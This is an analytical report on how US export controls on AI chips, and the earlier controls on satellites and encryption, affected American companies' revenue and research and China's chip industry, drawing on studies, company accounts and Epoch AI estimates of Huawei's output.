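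If $857 million is 2.5 per cent of the average supplier's value, that value was about $34 billion. Half of the suppliers had assets of less than about $2 billion, so a few very large companies probably account for most of the total. The reaction also varied a lot, and after a quarter of the listings the supplier's shares did at least 2.4 per cent better than expected.

The fall in share prices reflects shareholders' expectations of lower or riskier profits and doesn't show what managers did next. Its size gives a clue about how long shareholders expected the harm to last. For a company whose shares trade at 20 times its yearly profit, 2.5 per cent of the share price is half a year's profit. The suppliers' operating profit fell by about a quarter, so if shareholders had expected that to be permanent, the shares should have fallen by about a quarter too. Losing a quarter of profits for two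 years would account for a 2.5 per cent fall. Liberty Street Economics' *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), by the same economists, likewise takes the steady capital spending as a sign that controls hurt short-term profit more than long-term investment opportunities.

The market's reaction to the chip rules is harder to interpret. An index of the 30 largest American-listed chip companies fell 8 per cent after the October 2022 announcement and later recovered, according to CSIS. The recovery doesn't prove that the rules were harmless, because an AI boom began within weeks and would have lifted the index anyway.

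### Research spending at 30 chip companies

*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a CSIS paper by visiting fellow Andreas Schumacher, does examine research spending. Schumacher took the 30 companies that made up the same index in September 2024 and read the transcripts of their quarterly earnings calls with investors, counting a company as affected by a control if its managers said so. He then compared total research spending in the two years before each control with the two years after it, giving every company in a group equal weight.

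| Control | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Listing of Huawei, May 2019 | About +30% | About +30% |
| Chip rules, October 2022 | +68% | +27% |

After the Huawei listing, patent filings rose by 21 per cent at the affected companies and 12 per cent at the others. Schumacher could not make that comparison for 2022, because patent offices publish filings 18 months after they are made. He found no manager who told investors that the Huawei listing had reduced innovation, though managers have an incentive to sound confident on earnings calls.

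The 68 per cent is weak evidence that the 2022 rules did no harm. Those rules covered the processors and memory that go into AI data centres, so a company counted as affected largely because it sold AI hardware. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the rules came out, and demand for that hardware took off. Without the rules, research spending at these companies might have grown by 60 per cent or by 90. Comparing them with other companies cannot show which, because the others benefited less from the boom. Schumacher's own first explanation is the boom. He adds that governments were starting to subsidise chip makers, that the companies kept their most innovative customers in the United States and Taiwan, and that market leaders had enough profit to absorb a loss.

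The choice of companies also makes an optimistic result more likely, because a chip maker that had shrunk badly by September 2024 would probably have dropped out of the index.

The 2019 comparison is more informative because no similar boom separated the two groups, and it shows no gap in research spending. But the listing covered only Huawei and its affiliates. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen notes that Huawei stockpiled several years' worth of American chips before Washington closed the loopholes, so its suppliers may have lost little in the first year or so.

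Schumacher's results are still hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the objection, that research spending falls outright. They are compatible with Crosignani and colleagues' results, since a company can lose revenue and still protect its research budget, especially when its next product depends on that research.

### A model of complete separation

The largest estimate of lost research spending is a forecast of what would happen if American chip makers lost every customer in China. It comes from *Decoupling Risks*, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, published in November 2025. China bought $151.3 billion of chips in 2024 and American firms supplied 50.7 per cent of them, so these firms would lose about $77 billion in the first year, or 24 per cent of their worldwide revenue. They spent 17.7 per cent of revenue on research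 in 2024. If they kept to that share, their research spending would also fall by 24 per cent, from $56.2 billion to about $43 billion.

ITIF also ran milder cases.

| Share of Chinese revenue lost | Revenue lost | Research lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $77 billion | $14 billion |
| 50% | $38 billion | $7 billion |
| 25% | $19 billion | $3 billion |
| 10% (controls on listed firms only) | $8 billion | $1 billion |

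ITIF calls the full separation hypothetical, and no government has imposed it. The $77 billion includes ordinary chips in cars, phones and factory machines, most of which remain legal to sell to most Chinese buyers.

ITIF makes two important assumptions, that every lost Chinese sale is lost for good and that no one else buys the chips. The New York Fed results suggest that this is roughly right for an ordinary chip maker with spare capacity, at least for three years, but it is probably wrong for a maker of scarce AI chips.

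The other assumption is that research stays at 17.7 per cent of revenue. ITIF describes this as cautious, and it is if the sales really disappear. With the square-root research curve from the market-size model, a market 24 per cent smaller would cut research by about 42 per cent, compared with 24 per cent if the share stayed constant. But Nvidia's research spending hasn't followed its revenue that closely, growing by 47 per cent between early 2024 and early 2025 while revenue grew by 69 per cent. Companies plan research years ahead, so their spending may also fall more slowly than revenue when they lose sales.

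ITIF also measures the loss in research spending against projected growth. It forecasts that American chip makers that had left China entirely would spend $57 billion on research five years later, slightly more than in 2024 but $15 billion less than if the Chinese market had stayed open.

### What the controls cost Nvidia

Nvidia's accounts show the effect of an actual control on the company with the most to lose. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, mainly for China to comply with earlier rules. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell even that chip.

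NVIDIA (2025) reported that, in the quarter that ended on 27 April, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the change and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it could no longer sell and components it had promised to buy, which cut its gross margin from about 71 per cent to 61. For the following quarter, it expected total revenue of about $45 billion after losing a further $8 billion of H20 sales, or about 15 per cent of what it would otherwise have sold. That three-month loss is larger than the annual loss for the whole American industry in ITIF's mildest case. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on the MI308, its own chip for China. For both companies, the charge was about a tenth of a quarter's revenue.

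Nvidia's research spending rose to $4.0 billion in the quarter of the charge, from $2.7 billion a year earlier. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia revenue soars, but Huang laments China export controls* reported that the company's shares rose after the results, and suggested that strong revenue growth was why the charge did not worry investors. The charge was also smaller than the $5.5 billion that Nvidia had warned of a month earlier.

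Eighteen months later, the same sums look small. Of the $115.8 billion in revenue that NVIDIA reported for the quarter that ended in October 2026, $2.5 billion would be about 2 per cent and $4.5 billion about 4 per cent. The company's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter includes no revenue from sales of data-centre processors to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

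Nvidia also has plenty of money for research. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in that quarter, three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, most of which went to research. Extra revenue from China would probably have gone to shareholders too. So the simplest version of the objection, that Chinese sales pay for American research, does not hold, at least for Nvidia.

Market size still affects the incentive to do research, for a rich company as much as a poor one. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, valued the closed Chinese market at $50 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue for the financial year ending in January 2027 should be about $424 billion, so China might have made up a tenth of its potential market. On the square-root curve, losing a tenth of the market cuts research by about a fifth. That prediction holds only if Nvidia could have made the extra chips.

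### Why a sold-out chip maker loses little

Suppose a company can make 100 chips and charges a fixed price. Chinese buyers want 20 chips at that price. The effect of closing the Chinese market depends on how many chips other buyers want.

| Wanted elsewhere | Sold with China open | Sold with China closed | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 70 | 90 | 70 | 20 |

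In the top row, the company sells everything it makes with or without the controls. American or European customers buy the chips that would have gone to China, and they wait less for them.

Demand for Nvidia's chips has exceeded supply for some time. In November 2025 the company announced that its processors for cloud data centres had sold out. In August 2026 it predicted that revenue would grow 70 per cent in its next financial year while demand grew 100 per cent (Gerut 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). If both figures are right and supply had matched demand at the start, 15 per cent of orders would go unfilled a year later. Kress, the interim chief executive, has named silicon wafers, advanced packaging and chip substrates as the bottlenecks (IT Masters Mag, *Nvidia Q3 2027*). A day after BIS released its November 2026 rule, she told analysts that "with demand far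 exceeding supply, we expect our performance to remain strong" (NDTV Profit, *'Momentum Is Real'*).

The H20 shows one limit of this argument. Customers elsewhere were short of Nvidia's best chips in early 2025, but they did not want a chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened. Nvidia also could not recover the factory time and memory it had already used to make H20s. A sudden control can therefore leave even a sold-out company with specialised products it cannot sell, and the company can switch production only later.

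Supply controls can also lower the prices that chip makers are able to charge. A company that already charges as much as buyers will pay loses revenue when a group of them leaves, even if it sells the same number of chips. Nvidia's customers still queue for chips at current prices, which suggests that it could charge more, so this loss is probably small for now.

The argument is also weaker over a longer period, because capacity can grow. Foundries and memory makers decide how much to build based on the orders they expect, and years of Chinese orders would have justified more factories. Losing the Chinese market may cost Nvidia nothing in 2026 but still leave it with fewer chips to sell in 2030.

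Companies that sell chipmaking machines had a similar experience. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told analysts in July 2024 that the company bases its sales forecasts on global demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them. Allen concludes in his CSIS study that the controls moved demand for advanced machines from China to places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, while China increased its purchases of older ones. At the three largest American equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, revenue from China grew faster than revenue from the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024.

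Some of that growth came from Chinese factories buying machines early because they expected tighter rules. By mid-2024, the heads of two Dutch equipment makers expected those factories to buy less while they installed the machines they already had.

The United States lost manufacturing more than research. In 2016 the three firms' sales of machines to China were about 1.1 times the value of all such machines shipped there from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1. Early versions of the rules covered goods leaving the United States but often not those that American companies made abroad, and the firms expanded their factories in Singapore and Malaysia. Allen's industry sources told him that much of the shift began as a legal way around the controls.

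### When demand weakens

A chip maker should worry about the lower rows of the table. When orders elsewhere fall to 90, the company would have sold 10 more chips with China open, and when they fall to 70, it loses the sale of all 20 chips that Chinese buyers wanted. Chinese demand is therefore worth most to the company when orders elsewhere are weakest. A control takes away this kind of insurance, and the loss isn't visible while business is good.

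Losing that insurance would hurt Nvidia more than it once would have. The company has promised suppliers $390 billion for components and production capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware, and $203 billion of that falls due in the financial year that starts in early 2027. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75 per cent that year, to around $740 billion, with a gross margin of 72 to 73 per cent. At that margin, its production would cost roughly $200 billion, so it has already committed to spending about as much as it expects production to cost that year.

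If orders were a fifth below forecast, Nvidia would take in about $150 billion less revenue than expected and could be left with some $40 billion of components it didn't need, nine times the H20 charge. It could probably postpone or resell some of them. A Chinese market worth $50 billion would make up a third of the lost revenue, if Nvidia were allowed to sell there and Chinese companies wanted to buy.

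Kress has pointed to one possible source of a shortfall. Many newer cloud companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, and some AI developers, are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit ratings can support, so their orders depend on lenders as well as users.

Chip makers outside the AI boom are already in the lower rows. CSIS estimated in 2024 that Qualcomm could lose more than $10 billion of revenue that year after Huawei, which used to buy its phone processors, began to use its own. Micron's revenue fell by 49 per cent in its 2023 financial year. China banned some of Micron's memory chips in May 2023, apparently in retaliation for the American rules, but the whole memory industry was in a slump, so the ban can explain only part of the fall. ITIF's assumption that a lost sale stays lost is much more reasonable for companies like these.

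### The industry's reply about scale

Chip companies and their allies answer that one good year proves little because the danger builds up slowly. Design and factory costs are largely fixed, so a company that sells more can charge less for each chip and still have more left for research. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes a worst-case "death spiral" in which lost sales cut research spending, worse products lose more sales, and research spending falls again.

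Whether such a spiral keeps going depends on how much each dollar of research earns. Suppose a company loses $10 billion of sales and spends 17.7 per cent of its revenue on research. Its research falls by $1.77 billion. If each of those dollars would have brought in $3 of later sales, it loses another $5.3 billion, then $2.8 billion, and so on:

$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.177 \times 3} \approx 21$$

The first loss roughly doubles and then the spiral stops. It would continue indefinitely only if the last dollar of research brought in more than $5.65 of sales. The American industry averages $5.65 of sales per dollar of research (1 divided by 0.177), and with diminishing returns the last dollar should bring in less than the average. So a shrinking research budget probably makes the original loss considerably larger without destroying the company. But the calculation leaves out rivals, which matter most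 to Huang's version of the argument.

On Nvidia's earnings call in May 2025, Huang worried more about which company's hardware AI developers would learn to use than about Nvidia's research budget. He said that half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that "the platform that wins China is positioned to lead globally". If those researchers write their software for Chinese chips, he argued, Chinese chip makers gain a protected home market and can then compete abroad. Nvidia might then keep every American customer for years but later lose ground everywhere else.

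This is the most serious form of the objection, and a few years of excellent results cannot refute it. But it assumes that Nvidia could have kept the Chinese market if the US government had allowed it. After the government let H20 sales resume in 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them in the quarter that ended in October, and large orders it had expected never came. A VectorShift summary of the earnings call attributes this to politics and stronger Chinese competition. Allen points out that China set targets for replacing imported chips and chipmaking equipment in 2015, three years before the modern American controls began. Some of the $50 billion would therefore have gone to Chinese suppliers anyway, though the controls may well have sped up the shift.

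ITIF forecasts that Chinese chip makers would gain about $9 billion of the $77 billion in sales that American firms would lose, while South Korea would gain more than twice as much. ITIF allocated the lost sales according to each country's existing share of the world market for each type of chip. That method is a poor guide to AI processors, because Chinese buyers have few foreign alternatives to American designs, and it leaves out the growth in Chinese firms' abilities that Huang fears. If he is right, the harm should appear first in Nvidia's sales in countries outside China where buyers can choose between American and Chinese chips, and only some years later in the company's research spending.

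## Earlier export controls on satellites and encryption

The chip controls are only four years old and officials keep changing them, so nobody knows their long-run effect on American companies. Washington kept its earlier controls on commercial satellites and encryption (scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it) for years before relaxing them, so their effects can be studied over a longer period. American satellite makers lost a large part of the world market, though the control probably caused no more than half of the loss. American software companies kept growing under the encryption controls, despite industry forecasts of losses in the tens of billions of dollars.

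### How satellites became munitions

The State Department licenses weapons exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover everything on the Munitions List. In 1996 the government took commercial communications satellites off that list and put them under the Commerce Department's less strict export rules. The same year, a Chinese rocket crashed with an American-built satellite on board. Engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, reviewed the Chinese investigation without a licence, and the Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led China to the true cause. Members of Congress feared that such advice would also improve Chinese missiles, and Congress returned commercial satellites and all related equipment to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999. Chao (2009), in *Written Testimony*, told a congressional committee that even a simple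 bolt in a satellite by then counted as a munition.

American satellite makers needed approval to export and to discuss technical details with a foreign customer or insurer. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which drew on a government survey of 202 space companies, shows that delay did more harm than refusal. Officials refused only about 1 per cent of applications, but the average wait for an agreement allowing technical talks rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006, while a French rival could start talking at once. Allies went through the same process as China, although they bought 73 per cent of the exports.

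Some long-standing customers left American satellite makers. According to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*, the operator Arabsat chose the European maker Astrium over its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, in 2003, mainly because it feared that licensing would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also moved an order to Astrium. Small American suppliers had the most trouble with the paperwork. Compliance cost sellers of finished satellites and services about 1 per cent of their foreign sales, and makers of simple components nearly 8 per cent.

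### How much of the lost market share the rule explains

The Air Force Research Laboratory measured the American share of the world market in three ways.

| Measure | Before the rule | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary communications satellites only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

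Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator. The middle row also includes the large low-orbit fleets that American companies built in the late 1990s for the satellite phone companies Iridium and Globalstar. When the telecoms boom ended, both went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled another planned fleet. American makers therefore lost a kind of business that their European rivals had mostly never had.

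The slump can't explain everything, though, because a general slump would have hurt both American and foreign makers. The Air Force Research Laboratory's figures show that American makers earned about a third less per year in 2001–03 than in 1996–2000, while foreign makers earned about 40 per cent more. Foreign makers could have gained because of the rule or because they had better products. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reported that the State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites.

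The timing helps to separate these causes. Analysts record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, which The Space Review puts at 20 to 30 months after the order. The American share of revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1999 to 52 per cent in 2000 and 40 per cent in 2001, then stayed near that level until 2006. The rule can explain little of the drop in 2000, which was about half of the total decline, because operators had ordered nearly all the satellites launched that year before the rule took effect. Some customers, though, may have reacted as soon as Congress passed the law in 1998. The drop in 2001 fits the rule's timing.

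*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) applies the same delay between order and launch to the years before the rule. Many of the satellites launched in 1996–98 were ordered in the early 1990s, when satellites were also on the Munitions List. American companies had won their 63 per cent share largely under the strict system, when their foreign rivals were weaker.

### Four estimates of lost sales

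The Space Review estimated lost sales by counting the orders that American makers lost in China or decided not to bid for elsewhere. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked companies what they had lost because of licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) asked the same question in a larger survey, which included 995 organisations that exported under the controls. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law* reported the highest estimate, which came from a lobby group, the Aerospace Industries Association.

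| Estimate | Years | Total lost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Review | 1999–2005 | $2.5–6.0 billion | $0.4–0.9 billion |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | 2003–2006 | $2.35 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 2009–2012 | $1–2 billion | $0.25–0.5 billion |
| Aerospace Industries Association | 1999–2009 | $20.8 billion | $1.9 billion |

Satellite makers worldwide took in about $10 billion a year in 2002–06. If American companies had kept 63 per cent of that, they would have taken in about $2.2 billion a year more than they did. The lobby group's figure is close to that whole amount, which would mean that the slump and better competitors caused almost none of the loss. The Air Force Research Laboratory's figure is about a quarter of it. That is probably too low for satellites, because the survey did not count customers who never asked an American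 company for an offer, although companies that wanted the rule relaxed also had a reason to exaggerate. Based on these figures and the timing, the rule seems to have caused between a quarter and a half of the lost market share.

### Satellites without American parts

American controls also applied to foreign satellites that contained American parts, which gave foreign makers a reason to replace those parts so that the controls no longer applied, a practice called design-out. Suppose a European company would earn $30 million on a satellite for a Chinese customer, and the satellite contains ten American parts that would each cost $2 million to replace. Replacing only nine would gain nothing, because Washington could still block the sale over the tenth. Replacing all ten would cost $20 million, less than the company would earn on the sale, and it could sell the new design to later customers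 too. An American supplier of cheap, harmless parts can therefore lose sales because another American company's part is sensitive.

The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. The European Space Agency funded the development of competing parts, and one European star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing, was redesigned to replace American components with French ones. One American company described itself as "the supplier of last choice". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, 128 respondents said that the controls had helped create foreign competitors. Some of those competitors later sold their parts in the United States, and they had lower costs because they could also sell everywhere else.

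However, these satellites turned out to contain controlled American parts. In 2013 Thales Alenia Space announced that its American suppliers had misclassified hardware since about 2000, according to SpaceNews. One supplier, Aeroflex, had sent 100 custom-made chips to France for these satellites, which later flew on Chinese rockets. Aeroflex agreed to pay an $8 million fine. Even a large European manufacturer with a strong reason to avoid American parts had not eliminated them in a decade, and by then it had abandoned the product line.

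Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, but Hoffner notes that the first ITAR-free satellite did not fly until April 2005. If the share was measured by launches, the new design contributed nothing to the increase. Europe also had its own reasons to build up a space industry. Young (2009) told Congress in *Record Testimony* that foreign space programmes would have grown anyway, but that American controls had sped them up.

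### What changed when the rule was relaxed

President Obama signed a law in January 2013 that let him return control of satellite exports to the Commerce Department, and the change took effect in November 2014. Exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism remained banned. American makers could sell more easily to allies, but they did not regain the customers who had most wanted ITAR-free satellites.

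The American share had already recovered by then. Hoffner reports that it was near its old level by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while the strict rule was still in force. The figures include satellites for the US government, which buys from American makers whatever the export rules are, so the recovery is weaker evidence that the rule did little harm than Hoffner suggests. Chao estimated that the American space industrial base got 90 to 95 per cent of its revenue from the government. A few expensive military launches could have raised the share without any gain in foreign sales.

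Orders for commercial communications satellites are a better test. Mowry (2000), in *A Strangled Industry*, reported that American makers' share for geostationary satellites fell from 75 per cent in 1995–99 to 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2000. In 2015 American makers won 11 of 17 commercial communications satellite orders, or 65 per cent, according to Reuters' *Satellite industry revenue tops $208 billion in 2015*. With so few orders a year, two contracts can move the share by 12 percentage points, so these figures show a recovery but not how much of it the relaxation caused.

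### The limits on encryption

An encryption key is a number, and the simplest way to break encryption is to try every possible key. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles that count, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find.

In the early 1990s encryption software was also on the Munitions List. From 1992 American companies could get quick approval to export mass-market programs if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez decrypted a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

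Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to assess the policy. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), its committee recommended that the government relax the controls without ending them, and make products with 56-bit encryption easy to export. The committee could only place the affected market somewhere between a few hundred million dollars a year, if it counted just the products people bought for their security, and tens of billions, if it counted all the hardware and software that might include encryption.

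Industry forecasts of the losses from encryption controls were at the high end. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer company chief executives, warned that American companies could lose $60 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs by 2000 because of the controls. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that the economy would lose $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. Losses that large make sense only if foreign customers who couldn't get strong encryption from an American company would buy the whole computer system from someone else.

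The government relaxed the limits in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to develop a way for officials to recover keys. In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products. From January 2000 companies could export retail software with keys of any length to most buyers after a single technical review.

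Microsoft's yearly revenue rose from about $9 billion in 1996 to $23 billion in 2000, and American companies still dominated operating systems, browsers and databases. If American companies had lost tens of billions of dollars, foreign companies should have gained much of it. SAP of Germany, the largest specialist software company outside the United States, had revenue of only about €6 billion in 2000, and encryption had little to do with why customers bought its business software. Foreign companies did gain in the small market for security products. Thawte, a South African company that sold certificates for secure websites, grew quickly enough for its American rival VeriSign to buy it for $575 million.

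This record doesn't completely refute the forecasts, because they were based on the controls staying in place and because the internet boom would have hidden a modest loss. A loss of a few hundred million dollars a year, the committee's lowest figure, is quite possible.

### Why software companies kept their customers

Encryption had more foreign alternatives than satellites did. A team at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999. But most customers wanted a browser or an office program that included encryption, and foreign programmers could replace the encryption alone. Eric Young and Tim Hudson in Australia wrote a free encryption library that anyone could use, and another Australian program, Fortify, upgraded the weak version of Netscape's browser to 128-bit encryption. This was design-out too, but Netscape kept the customer, whereas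 a satellite operator that wanted to avoid American rules had to buy a different satellite.

The controls also differed in other ways that affect how long a loss lasts.

| | Satellites | Encryption | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker version legal to export | No | Yes | At times |
| Length of strict control | 15 years | About 8 years, relaxed in stages | 4 years so far |
| Time until a lost customer buys again | Often 15 years | Months to a few years | A few years |
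| Demand at home | Weak, apart from government | Booming | Booming |

A satellite maker that misses an order may wait 15 years for the customer to need a replacement. It also loses money and experience that would help it design the next model. American companies introduced no new satellite platform between 1999 and 2006, while European companies introduced three. European governments also invested directly in their manufacturers, however. Software companies, by contrast, could replace weak encryption with strong encryption by offering a download.

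AI chips currently have more in common with encryption software than with satellites. They go out of date quickly, and American demand is so strong that Nvidia has more orders than it can fill. Nvidia also sold weaker versions of its chips in China for several years, but a weaker version remains attractive only if officials keep raising the limit. Forty-bit encryption was acceptable to many customers in 1992, and by 1997 a student could break it in a few hours. Similarly, a fixed limit on chip performance becomes stricter as the best chips improve. Chinese customers who cannot buy a good enough American chip cannot make up the difference with a small program, so they have to replace the whole product, as satellite buyers did. The Chinese government was already encouraging them to do so.

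Chipmaking equipment has more in common with satellites than AI chips do, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most advanced machines. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, which covers events up to late 2023, notes that the Dutch and Japanese governments restrict fewer products than Washington does. A Chinese factory that cannot buy an American machine may therefore have a good foreign alternative, and whichever machine it buys will stay in use for many years.

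Much of the damage from the satellite rule came from losing friendly customers who would probably have received a licence but did not want to wait for it. The November 2026 chip rule creates a similar risk in the five countries that now need licences, including Malaysia and Brazil. Their data-centre companies have fewer alternatives than Arabsat had, because Chinese chip makers can supply only a small fraction of what Nvidia can. If Chinese production grows while American licences take months, American suppliers will be less protected from losing these customers.

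## How China's chip industry responded to being cut off

When an export control stops an American company from selling a part to a Chinese customer, the customer goes short of that part, but Chinese companies that can make it lose their strongest competitor. Investment in China could therefore fall or rise. After a 2007 American rule, the affected Chinese firms did more research but ended up with less capital. In late 2026, China's AI chip makers have eager customers and generous government support, but Huawei, the largest, still produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

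### Firms that lost American parts in 2007

In June 2007 BIS tightened its rules on exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. An American exporter of a listed product now needed a licence if it knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put the product to military use. Small exporters struggled to trace a Chinese company's links with the army, and many stopped selling rather than risk prosecution.

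The draft rule of July 2006 covered 77 categories of goods. After reviewing how useful each one was to an army, how much of it American firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere, officials dropped 18 categories and controlled the other 59. The dropped categories gave economists an unusually good comparison. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed about 10,400 Chinese firms from 2000 to 2013. It counted firms as affected if they had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007. The comparison firms had imported some of the 18 dropped products and none of the 59.

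| Outcome | Change relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the US | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications on controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Patent applications on other technologies | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on applications | +30.4% |
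| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

The firms found some replacements in other countries, but their total imports of these goods still fell by more than half. They responded with research, and their patenting rose in unrelated fields too, so they were probably redesigning products as well as copying the missing parts. Patenting increased within two years and stayed higher for at least six. Privately owned firms accounted for most of the increase.

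The last two rows of the table show that the rule affected different kinds of investment differently, which the usual objection to supply controls overlooks. The affected firms spent more on research than they otherwise would have, but they had less capital and sold slightly less. Counting only factories and machines would suggest that the rule had deterred investment.

In the same study, Chinese companies that supplied the affected firms with domestic versions of the controlled goods filed 361 per cent more patent applications on the controlled technologies than their baseline. But the baseline was tiny, and the increase came to about 0.07 applications per supplier per year, or some 90 a year among 1,321 suppliers. The tax records that identify the suppliers begin only in 2014, so a company that started making a controlled part because of the rule, and patented it along the way, would look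 like an existing supplier that had become more inventive.

When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in research spending did not, so the evidence on spending is weaker. Government policy could also explain part of the result. Beijing launched a fifteen-year plan for home-grown technology in 2006, and the controlled goods were the ones with the most military value, so firms in those fields may have attracted more state support just as the rule was introduced. Still, the rule probably caused much of the increase, because research and patenting at affected and unaffected firms had moved together before 2007, and state direction would not obviously favour private firms.

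### Why AI chips are a harder case

The chip controls also cover the machines used to make chips. By contrast, a Chinese company could probably still buy most of the machines needed to make its own version of most of the goods controlled in 2007. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to China. SMIC would otherwise have received it in 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). SMIC instead prints its finest patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and more prone to error.

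A patent covers an idea, and its owner need never make anything. Making chips in volume depends heavily on yield, the share of finished dies (pieces of silicon) that work. If defects fall at random across a wafer, with D defects per square millimetre, a die of area A escapes them all with probability

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

AI chips need large dies, which are harder to make without defects. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect rate that leaves 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies working would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. This is probably why Huawei shrank the two dies in its newest AI chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, which at that defect rate would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent. The smaller dies also do less arithmetic, and McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper, that Huawei's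 2026 chips have less computing power than their predecessor. The actual yields are uncertain. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a September 2026 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 26 per cent of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies work, against 90 per cent of TSMC's.

Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting gains in productivity. Chinese chip firms could well have filed many more patents since 2022 without producing many more good chips.

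### What Huawei can make

Huawei designs the Ascend series, the leading Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips that are on average more than six times as powerful. In total computing power, Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, which would equal about 23 million.

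High-bandwidth memory limits that output more than the processors do. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that Huawei needed at most 20,000 to make millions of Ascend dies a month. But the United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies had only begun to make it. Epoch AI worked out which memory Huawei could put in each chip:

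| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign memory |

Some of the rise in Huawei's Ascend production since 2024 depended on foreign parts that the company may be unable to buy again. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory in the last months before the restriction took effect, and Epoch AI expects what is left to run out in 2026. Huawei also got round the American rules by buying about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company.

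Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone would have supported only about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2026. Epoch AI expects that share to reach about 1 per cent in 2028, when domestic memory could support the equivalent of a million H100s a year, eight or nine times as many as in 2026. Nvidia's output would grow fourfold over the same period, from the equivalent of 23 million H100s to nearly 100 million.

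Huawei's individual chips are falling further behind Nvidia's in arithmetic speed. Its Ascend 950DT is half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT at the low-precision calculations that many AI models now use, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Huawei's chips compare better on memory. According to Inc. Russia, Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by nine months, to early 2027. It should read memory at 9.6 terabytes a second, against 8 for Nvidia's B200, though it will be less than half as fast at arithmetic.

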